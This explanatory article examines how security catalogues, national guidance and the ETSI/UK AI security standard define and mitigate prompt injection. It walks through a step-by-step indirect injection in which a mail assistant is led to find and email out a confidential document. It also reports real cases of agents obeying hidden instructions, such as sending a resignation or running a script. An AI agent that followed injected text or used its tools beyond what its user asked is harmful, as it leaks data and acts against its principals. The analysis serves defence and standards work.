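# How AI security standards and government guidance handle prompt injection

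## What prompt injection is and why no complete fix is known

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies now build these models into mail clients, browsers and customer-service systems, where they process material written by strangers and can trigger actions with real consequences. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, now ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks to language-model applications, and the cyber security agencies of Germany and the United Kingdom have warned that no reliable fix exists. Standards and government guidance therefore call for developers to use controls that make an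 attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging when it does.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions directly to the model. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 post by Martin R for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes an attack on MathGPT, an application that used a model to turn plain-language questions into code and then ran the code. A security researcher noticed this, used it to get into the machine hosting the application, and extracted a secret access key before disclosing the attack.

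In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a page, email or file, and the model reads it later while doing a task for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the paper that set out this form of the attack, observed that everyone had until then assumed the person prompting the model was its user. Once an application fetches documents on its own, anyone who can get it to read a document can pass instructions to the model. Such text is untrusted content, meaning it comes from someone who should not be able to give the model instructions.

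Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the two often use similar wording. A user who jailbreaks a model bypasses restrictions that its developer trained into it, usually to get content that it would otherwise refuse to produce. In 2023, Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns over possible AI prompt injection attacks* described prompt injection as an attack on the applications that developers build on top of a model. The attacker can then use whatever the application is allowed to do. Because the request can be innocuous, such as forwarding a file or recommending a shop, training a model to refuse harmful content does little to prevent the attack.

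Sources define prompt injection differently. *Not what you’ve signed up for* lists bypassing content restrictions as one use of direct injection, and Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Published figures for "prompt injection" may therefore measure different attacks.

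### One attack, step by step

An assistant that reads an employee's incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send mail is an example of an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. To open a file or send a message, the model produces a tool call, which is a request for other software to do it. An indirect injection against this assistant could work as follows.

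1. An outsider sends the employee an ordinary-looking message. Besides the visible text it holds a passage for the assistant, which asks for a confidential document and gives an outside address to send it to. The employee may have no chance of seeing this passage: a font size of zero will hide it, and so will an encoding that a model reads easily and a person does not.
2. Nothing happens until the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
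3. The application fetches the new messages and assembles a single prompt out of the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of every message, the outsider's included.
4. The model continues this text. If the attack works, the continuation is a tool call for a file search, where it should have been a summary.
5. The application runs the search with the employee's permissions and adds the document to the prompt.
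6. The model produces another tool call, to send mail, and the application sends the document out. The summary that the employee finally reads need not mention any of this.

All the conventional software in this chain worked as designed. The mail server delivered a valid message, and the file system confirmed that the employee had the required access rights.

Similar attacks have worked on real products. Slides from a course at UT Austin cite EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw through which one email made Microsoft Copilot send files out. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. The attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's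 resignation to the chief executive.

### Why the flaw persists

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes a probability for every possible next token,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

the application picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again. In the mail assistant, the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the outsider's message all sit somewhere in $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The formula has no separate slot for "text with authority". Developers do insert markers that show where one speaker's text ends and another's begins, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and a model's respect for them is a tendency that it picked up in training. No code outside the model checks it.

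Mixing commands with data has also caused security problems in databases, but there engineers have a clean fix. Applications query databases in a language called SQL. A careless application pastes what a visitor types into a web form directly into the text of a query. The database then parses the whole string, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does. This is called SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the application prevents this by first sending the command with an empty slot for the visitor's input. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before the input goes into the slot. It can then store the input or compare it with other values, but cannot execute it. If a visitor enters SQL as a surname, the database searches for people with that surname. This guarantee covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody has thought of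 yet.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, argues in its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that language models offer nothing equivalent. He says that detecting injections, training models to put instructions above data and marking which passages are data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He still recommends some of these methods as ways to make attacks harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that he called them doomed to failure, but he did not write that.

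Another difficulty would remain even if prompts were better engineered. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but a mail assistant is useful only because the model interprets the mail. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) pointed out in its 2023 warning that ordinary language uses the same sentences to inform and to command. If a colleague writes that she needs the budget by Friday, a good summary reports the request, and an assistant with instructions to handle routine mail perhaps ought to act on it. Whether her sentence counts as data or as an instruction depends on who she is and what the employee wanted, neither of which can be determined from the wording.

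### How two governments came to call it inherent

Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, published their first report on indirect injection in February 2023. By their account, it helped prompt Germany's BSI to take up the issue. BSI covered the attack in a general paper on language models, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), which first appeared on 3 May. In July it issued a formal cybersecurity warning specifically about indirect injection.

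That warning, titled *Indirect Prompt Injections* in English (BSI, 2023), calls the missing separation between data and instructions an "intrinsic weakness" of the technology. BSI had reproduced some of the published attacks itself. It knew of no reliable mitigation that did not also significantly limit what the system could do, and its advice consists largely of such limits: keeping the model away from insecure sources, having a person authorise critical actions, confining the possible actions to the minimum for the task, and making them reversible or running them in a segregated environment. BSI thought filters could block known attacks but would struggle with variations. It also noted that a manipulated chatbot might argue convincingly for the approval of a malicious action, which could make human authorisation less reliable.

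The NCSC followed on 30 August 2023 with two posts. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with the technology. In his example, a bank's assistant answers questions about a customer's spending. An attacker sends the customer a transaction with an injection in the reference field. When the customer asks about this month's spending, the assistant reads the reference and moves money to the attacker. He advised designing the system so that its owner could accept the worst thing the application has permission to do.

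The 2025 post changes the emphasis of the 2023 post but does not reverse it. In 2023, David C mentioned SQL injection only as an example of a classical attack that engineers understand and know how to solve. The 2025 post can look like a reversal because press coverage had compared the two attacks, as in ThreatDown's headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. By December 2025, David C had met many web-security professionals who thought prompt injection was related to SQL injection, and he called the comparison dangerous. People who accept it will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and may believe a vendor who claims to sell one.

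### The confused deputy

David C proposes replacing the comparison to code injection with an older idea, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user with no right to access those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to write the output there, which destroyed the records.

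The mail assistant fits the pattern closely, because an outsider who cannot search the company's files supplies only words to an assistant that can. Hardy's compiler can be fixed, however. If each request carries the authority of whoever made it, the compiler tries to open the billing file with the user's permission and fails. David C regards a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy that cannot be fixed this way, because the requests reach it blended into one text. He concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a cure, and that a system that cannot tolerate the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are applied) may be a poor use for a language model.

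He divides his practical advice into four groups and aligns them with TS 104 223, a baseline security specification from the European standards body ETSI.

- **Awareness.** Developers need to know that this class of vulnerability exists, and the people who own the risk need to know that no product or appliance will remove it.
- **Secure design.** David C calls it the most important step to design on the assumption that the model is confusable. Protection should come mainly from deterministic controls, safeguards in ordinary code whose decision does not depend on a model's judgement. He endorses a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule the mail assistant could not search company files while it had a stranger's email in its prompt. In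 effect this is Hardy's remedy, moved from the deputy to the system around it.
- **Making attacks harder.** Marking external content as data lowers the chance that a model acts on it. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without end, and of any supplier that promises to "stop" prompt injection.
- **Monitoring.** Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so logs of model inputs, outputs and failed tool calls may expose one at an early stage.

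### How firm the claim is

The NCSC bases its position on how current models work. David C writes that they enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and concludes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the attack. The premise about architecture is sound. It means nobody can copy the parameterised query inside today's models, but not that every attacker will succeed against every model. A future architecture might carry the source of each token as a separate signal, or training might make failures so rare that most owners would accept them.

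Developers have mostly agreed with the agencies. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". The company's chief information security officer, quoted on Willison's blog, called it a "frontier, unsolved security problem". *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) takes a similar position on Google's office software. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker (one who tunes attacks against the defence under test) succeeded in about 1% of the attacks that its model Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk. These companies sell the products, so the admissions go somewhat against their interests, though they also lower what customers can expect. The Decoder,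 a technology news site, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's comparison with scams. It argued that people can learn to spot a scam but only the developer can repair the agent, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users.

The best evidence that prompt injection may be fixable is that models are getting better at resisting it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from Anthropic's system card that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This result is striking and deserves weight, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against the same model after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's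 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of automated direct attacks but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and external content, which is how they would reach a mail assistant.

A low attack success rate is also less reassuring in security than it would be in most fields, because attackers can keep trying. If one malicious email in a hundred works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts give an attacker no such advantage against a parameterised query. Training models to resist injection may well become good enough for many uses, but it does not give them the kind of protection that parameterised queries give databases.

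### Attacks in the wild

Most of the attacks above come from researchers. Google looked for other people's attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. Its analysts searched the pages for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to flag passages that seemed out of place in their documents, and checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mostly pranks, hints to AI summarisers, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, and efforts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but none showed much skill. Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not give the starting number.

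*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 crawl, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Website operators had placed 81% of them, often in parts of a page that browsers never display. In the full dataset, which includes finds from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Many of these injections are site owners' attempts to protect their content from AI crawlers, but they use the same mechanism as an attack. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

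Both studies began with lists of typical phrases, so they undercount injections worded differently. The undercount could be serious, because OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. Neither study had access to private mailboxes. The studies show that people already plant injections, mostly crude ones, on the open web, but they provide very little evidence of how often anyone targets an assistant like the one in the example.

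### Catalogues, guidance, standards and laws

Documents on prompt injection differ considerably in force. A catalogue, such as OWASP's list, names and describes threats so that engineers share a vocabulary, and nobody has to comply with it. Guidance, such as the BSI warning and the NCSC posts, is advice from a body with expertise or authority. A company that ignores it breaks no rule but may have to explain that decision after a breach.

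A standard sets out provisions that an organisation can claim to meet. Provisions worded with "shall" are required for conformity, while those worded with "should" are recommendations. Standards are usually voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them. A law binds everyone within its scope, and regulators or courts can enforce it, but legislators tend to write security duties in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. In the European Union, once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that meets it is presumed to conform with the matching parts of the law.

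## How threat catalogues define prompt injection

A threat catalogue gives each attack a name and an identifier, describes how it works and lists countermeasures. Its entries are useful mainly because other people can cite them. If a tester reports that a product is vulnerable to AML.T0051.001, the customer can look up the attack, and standards writers can cite the entry instead of describing the attack themselves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant to give later standards a common language. The 2025 edition has an index. According to slides by Vassilev, the index lets people refer to individual attacks and mitigations, and should help companies build products that check compliance.

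The main threat catalogues describe much the same attack, but they disagree about whether it needs an attacker and whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection.

### OWASP's list for applications

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is the first entry in the foundation's 2025 Top 10 for language-model applications. It defines direct injection as user input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended or unexpected ways, whether or not the user means harm. Under this definition, a user who pastes in a staff manual carries out a direct injection by accident if the model follows the manual's instructions. Indirect injection uses input from an external source, such as a website or a file. The entry also treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which makes the category much wider than the hijacking of applications.

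The entry recommends seven measures:

1. Constrain the model's behaviour by stating its role and limits in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).
2. Define the format of the output and check it with ordinary code.
3. Filter inputs and outputs.
4. Apply least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs.
5. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions.
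6. Keep external content separate and mark it as untrusted.
7. Test the system with simulated attacks.

OWASP acknowledges that it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" and offers seven measures to reduce the impact of prompt injection. These vary in strength. Instructions in the system prompt work only while the model follows them, and an injection can make it stop, whereas least privilege still limits the damage after the model has started following the attacker's instructions. Because the entry does not rank the measures by strength, a team could adopt the easiest ones, leave out those that limit the damage, and still claim to be following OWASP's advice.

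OWASP released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that the definition of prompt injection still covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers. The scope now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and injections that persist. Invicti, a security vendor, points out in its reading of the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that an injection written into an agent's stored memory affects every later session that draws on it.

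The bigger change concerns prevention. The 2025 entry only doubted that complete prevention was possible, but the new one, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, accepts that there is no clean equivalent of a parameterised query. OWASP now advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict beforehand what the model may do and where its output may go. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as wanting systems in which "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". The 2026 edition is close to the position David C set out for the NCSC eight months earlier.

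### Goal hijacking in OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents on 9 December 2025. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, among the real incidents behind the new list. The entry closest to prompt injection is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. LatticeFlow, a company that attaches tests to such lists, describes it as the risk that an adversary manipulates an agent's objectives, its choice of tasks or its decisions. Prompt injection is one way to do this, along with deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and poisoned external data.

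ASI01 therefore defines the attack by its result, an agent that pursues someone else's goal, while LLM01 starts from the input. The attack routes they cover overlap heavily. For example, a deceptive tool output that steers an agent is text that the model reads and obeys, which most people would call indirect prompt injection. Two other entries in the index of FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", cover what may follow such an attack. The second seems close to BSI's concern about human authorisation.

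The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, since an assistant may need permission to send mail but not the freedom to decide on its own when to send it.

OWASP has one list for models that are components inside an application and another for models that are actors with tools, memory and downstream effects. A chatbot that only answers questions is clearly a component, but one that looks up orders and issues refunds is harder to classify. Invicti advises anyone working near agents to use both lists.

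### MITRE's lists of techniques and weaknesses

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051) describes an adversary crafting malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the adversary's. This definition excludes accidents such as the one with the staff manual, and ATLAS lists jailbreaking separately. MITRE treats injection as an early step that gives the adversary a foothold for the rest of an operation.

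ATLAS splits prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. MITRE's *Indirect* defines the indirect form as a prompt that arrives through a separate data channel, for example in text or media from a database or website. The user may be unable to see it. A triggered injection takes effect when the user does something or a system event occurs. An attack can be both indirect and triggered, since the first term describes how the prompt arrives and the second describes when it takes effect.

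ATLAS offers less on defence. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, links the indirect form to two mitigations. One is telemetry logging, which means recording the model's inputs so that staff can identify unsafe prompts. Logging may reveal an attack but does not stop it. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, connects attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects that both involve, but nobody has yet defined any for indirect injection.

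ATLAS also labels each technique by maturity. In the copied data, direct injection is "realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, while indirect injection is only "demonstrated". A linked case study describes a February 2026 exercise in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer used a web page to make an agent called OpenClaw silently run a malicious script. The lower label for indirect injection is hard to reconcile with the injections that Google and others found on public web pages, though few of those were serious attacks.

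MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists flaws in software rather than attacks. In 2024, MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from external data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE files the entry under command injection, in the same broad family as SQL injection.

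That placement invites the comparison that David C called dangerous. In CWE's vocabulary, neutralising input means making sure that it cannot act as a command, a guarantee he says language models lack. The entry's advice is more modest than its title suggests. It recommends treating external input as untrusted, building prompts that keep it separate from the developer's text, and monitoring output from outside the model. It also recommends repeating each test, because the same prompt may produce different results.

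### NIST's taxonomy and the ISO draft

NIST's report classifies direct and indirect attacks separately. The direct class, "direct prompting", includes jailbreaks. In an indirect attack, someone other than the user controls a resource that the model reads. The report sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. According to the OECD's summary, the part on generative AI also covers misuse and the security of agents.

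Cisco, which employs one of the NIST report's co-authors, lists fraud, data extraction and the spread of malware among the possible results of an indirect attack. The mitigations it describes are training with human feedback, filtering inputs, and either using a second model as moderator or inspecting the model's internal workings. All of these aim to make an attack less likely to succeed, and none limits the damage if it does. NIST's report, by contrast, acknowledges that its mitigations for indirect injection do not give full protection, and suggests that designers assume attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted sources.

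People still mix up the terms in a shared taxonomy. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) described prompting attacks as inserting harmful data into the model's "learning pool". That is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with what a model learns from. In the mail-assistant attack, the outsider's message does not change the model and works only because it is in the prompt. An organisation that believed Nextgov's description might focus on vetting training data, which would not have stopped the message.

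ISO/IEC 27090, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers threats to AI systems. In 2025 it was still a draft international standard, the stage at which national members vote and comment on the text. ISO makes the title and scope public but sells the full text. The scope describes guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats specific to AI systems across their life cycle, so an organisation could follow the document but would find few requirements ("shall" provisions) to conform to. OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate project from the two OWASP Top 10 lists, has contributed material to the ISO/IEC document and is free to read. Its chapter *Input threats* places prompt injection among attacks that work through the inputs of a deployed system, and gives controls for that whole group before those for each attack.

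### The mail-assistant attack in each scheme

The mail-assistant attack from the previous section has a place in every scheme whose entries are public.

| Catalogue | Entry for the injected email | Where the stolen document belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) | LLM01, indirect | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | An outcome of ASI01 |
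| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, and arguably the triggered form | Separate techniques for exfiltration |
| CWE | CWE-1427 | Other weaknesses, such as faulty permissions |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | A violation of privacy |

Under OWASP's 2026 list, the assistant's power to send mail unsupervised would also count as Excessive Agency (LLM03). According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the list arranges its ten risks in rings, with prompt injection as an entry point on the outside, excessive agency as an amplifier in the middle, and disclosure of confidential data as an impact at the centre. OWASP's entry on output handling, another amplifier, would apply if the document leaked through a link or image in the assistant's reply.

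The catalogues classify variations of this story differently. If the employee coaxes the assistant into writing something its developer prohibits, OWASP calls this prompt injection, ATLAS has a separate technique for it, and NIST puts it under direct prompting. If a colleague innocently writes that someone should forward the budget to a supplier, and the assistant does so, the incident falls outside ATLAS because no adversary is involved, but OWASP's broad definition could well cover it. Two companies using different catalogues could therefore report different numbers of injections from identical logs.

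### What a place on the list is evidence of

OWASP based every earlier edition of its list for applications on a vote by practitioners. For 2026, it also used incidents from public databases, collecting 7,714 and finding enough detail to classify 6,639. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on the incidents alone.

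OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. This may be right, but the low count could have other causes. Attackers may rarely try injection. Victims may not notice an attack, as the employee with the mail assistant might not have, or they may notice and keep quiet. Whoever files the report may also record the leaked document and not the email that caused the leak, an easy mistake when one list ranks causes alongside their effects. The incident data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Invicti takes the low count to mean that "the defenses are working", and DCOD credits preventive filters.

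OWASP's project leaders treated misinformation differently from prompt injection. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and the leaders took this as a sign that practitioners underrate it. For prompt injection, they trusted the voters and gave reasons to discount the incident record. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they left little chance that incident data would lower the ranking of the risk that worries practitioners most. Voters presumably know best the threats they already work on, and some of the project's sponsors sell protection against those threats, though nothing suggests that sponsors influenced the result.

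Giving experts most of the weight is defensible because the incident records are so patchy. Prompt injection's first place then shows that practitioners consider it the most serious risk, but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The evidence for Excessive Agency is better, because the vote and the incidents agreed when it rose from sixth place to third. This partly supports OWASP's advice to concentrate on what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

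There is even less evidence for the catalogues' countermeasures than for their rankings. LLM01:2025 does not report an attack success rate with or without any of its seven measures, and ATLAS grades the maturity of attacks but not of mitigations. NIST's report is more useful because it reviews the research literature and discusses where each defence falls short. OWASP has a separate verification standard with requirements a tester can check. Someone working only from a catalogue can confirm that a product has an input filter, but has to attack the product to find out whether the filter stops attacks.

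## What the UK code of practice and the ETSI standard require

Unlike threat catalogues, the UK government's code of practice and the later European Standard from ETSI contain provisions that a company can claim to meet. None of these provisions deals specifically with prompt injection, so the protection they give against it depends on how developers and operators interpret very general wording.

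### From a UK code to a European Standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and builds on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023. When DSIT consulted on its plans in the summer of 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed the approach, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The code is voluntary. DSIT borrowed the words "shall" and "should" from standards bodies, but "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow the code.

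DSIT planned to take the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. In April 2025, ETSI's committee on securing AI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Its provisions match the code's apart from trivial changes in wording and new numbering. The code's provision 2.6, for example, became 5.1.2-6. National standards bodies approved the text in a process that ran from September to December, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The NCSC published David C's post on prompt injection the same day.

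The change of status created no duties for companies. It required national standards bodies to publish or endorse the standard, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard, by 30 September 2026. The Slovenian edition came out in January 2026. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* calls EN 304 223 the first "globally applicable" European Standard on AI security, but this means only that organisations outside Europe can use it too. The standard mentions the EU's AI Act to explain how its roles relate to those in the act. Nothing in its text identifies it as a harmonised standard, so a company cannot assume that meeting it gives a presumption of conformity with EU law.

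The provisions hardly changed between the specification and the standard, but some references changed status. In TS 104 223, OWASP's AI Exchange, MITRE's ATLAS mitigations and NIST's taxonomy of attacks were normative references, meaning documents necessary for applying the specification. In EN 304 223 they are informative, so an organisation can conform without reading them. The practical effect is probably small, because neither version required organisations to follow those documents' recommendations, but they were the closest thing in the specification to detailed advice on prompt injection.

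DSIT promised to update its code to mirror ETSI's text, and the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that this would happen soon. Four months later, on 19 May 2026, DSIT's page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* still described the update as a future step. The delay matters little for prompt injection because the two sets of provisions already agree.

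### The relevant provisions

The standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys it, a data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of its data, and an end-user uses it. In the mail-assistant example, the software company that built the assistant is the developer, the employer is the system operator and the employee is the end-user. An employer that built its own assistant would be both developer and system operator.

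| EN 304 223 | UK code | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | 2.2 | shall | Design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failure |
| 5.1.2-6 | 2.6 | shall | Grant only the permissions on other systems that its functions require, and assess their risk |
| 5.1.3-1 | 3.1 | shall / should | Analyse threats and manage risks (shall); address AI-specific attacks in threat modelling (should) |
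| 5.1.3-1.3 | 3.1.3 | shall | Apply controls to the risks found, weighing cost and risk tolerance |
| 5.1.3-2 | 3.2 | shall / should | Tell operators and end-users about threats that developers cannot resolve (shall); give details and advice (should) |
| 5.1.3-4 | 3.4 | should | Monitor and review the infrastructure, recognising that a higher level of risk will remain |
| 5.1.4-3 | 4.3 | shall | Where human oversight is a control, build and verify technical measures to make it reduce risk |
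| 5.2.1-4.1 | 5.4.1 | shall | Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs |
| 5.2.5-1 | 9.1 | shall | Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | 9.4.1 | should | Check that outputs do not give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system |
| 5.4.2-1 | 12.1 | shall | Log system and user actions |
| 5.4.2-2 to -4 | 12.2 to 12.4 | should | Analyse the logs, and monitor internal states and performance |

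ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives examples of how to meet each provision, though organisations can use other methods. It is based on the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. The guide works through four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud-detection system, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that releases a model openly. It does not explain how to verify conformity, which ETSI covers in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

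### A threat named only in the introduction

The introduction to ETSI's EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but the standard never uses the term "indirect prompt injection" again. It defines data poisoning and model inversion but not prompt injection, and its provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI-specific attacks. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in that data. All three examples concern what a model learned in training, whereas indirect prompt injection comes through material the model reads while in use, such as an email.

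The words "such as" leave the list open, and the duty to analyse threats covers all security risks. An operator who left prompt injection out of the threat model for a mail assistant would struggle to defend that choice. But covering AI-specific attacks is only recommended, with a "should", and a team that used the examples as a checklist would miss prompt injection, the attack most likely to matter.

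ETSI's guide does better, telling chatbot developers to build their threat models from OWASP's Top 10, which lists prompt injection first. It defines prompt injection as an attacker "using prompts" to produce unintended or harmful outputs. That definition fits someone typing to a chatbot better than someone sending an email that the model will read, although the guide mentions indirect injection by name elsewhere.

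Two neighbouring provisions also help, and both use "shall". Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires fresh threat modelling whenever someone adds or changes a setting, so an employer that later connected the mail assistant to its payment system would have to model the threats again. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to manage the risk from functions that the system does not need. The guide gives the example of a text-only support chatbot whose model can also handle other media, and recommends disabling those abilities. In an assistant that doesn't need to process images, this would block injections hidden in them.

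### What it means to withstand an attack without a fix

Provision 5.1.2-2 contains the standard's most direct requirement. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with inputs crafted to cause errors or unintended outcomes, which covers an email containing injected instructions. But ETSI does not define "withstand". If it means that the model never follows an injected instruction, no assistant that reads strangers' mail can conform, because nobody knows how to build a model that reliably does this. If it means that the whole system keeps the harm within tolerable limits when the model fails, a well-designed assistant can conform, but someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable.

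Parts of the guide support each interpretation. Its commentary on the provision says that organisations do not always prevent breaches and so need to plan for compromise, which favours the weaker interpretation. Its chatbot example favours the stronger one, because it recommends input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks". Validation works well on a postcode, which ordinary code can check against a fixed format, but an email has no fixed format, and a polite request in plain English can be an injection.

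The duty to sanitise inputs has the same problem. ETSI describes sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, which assumes that someone can recognise the malicious content. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is also unclear about which inputs it covers. The duty applies when "designing the model" and again when developers revise the model after feedback or continuous learning. This could be read narrowly to cover only the data used to build a model, and not the messages it receives in daily use. The word "inputs" supports a broader interpretation, but an operator could argue for either.

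ETSI handles prompt injection most realistically in provision 5.1.3-2, which covers threats that developers cannot resolve. The developer has to tell the operator about these threats, and the operator has to tell the end-users. ETSI's guide gives the example of a chatbot that summarises documents, whose operators need to know that it may be vulnerable to indirect injection so that they can add checks on PDF files and reviews. But the duty begins only once someone has recognised a threat as unresolved, so a developer who believes that a filter has solved the problem has nothing to pass on. End-users also can't do much with a warning if the malicious passage is invisible on screen.

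Provision 5.1.3-4 states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. David C treated residual risk as a reason to design for the worst case, but the standard links it only to a recommendation about monitoring. No provision requires anyone to work out or formally accept the blast radius, which is the most damage an attacker could do after taking control of a component.

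### Permissions, cost and oversight

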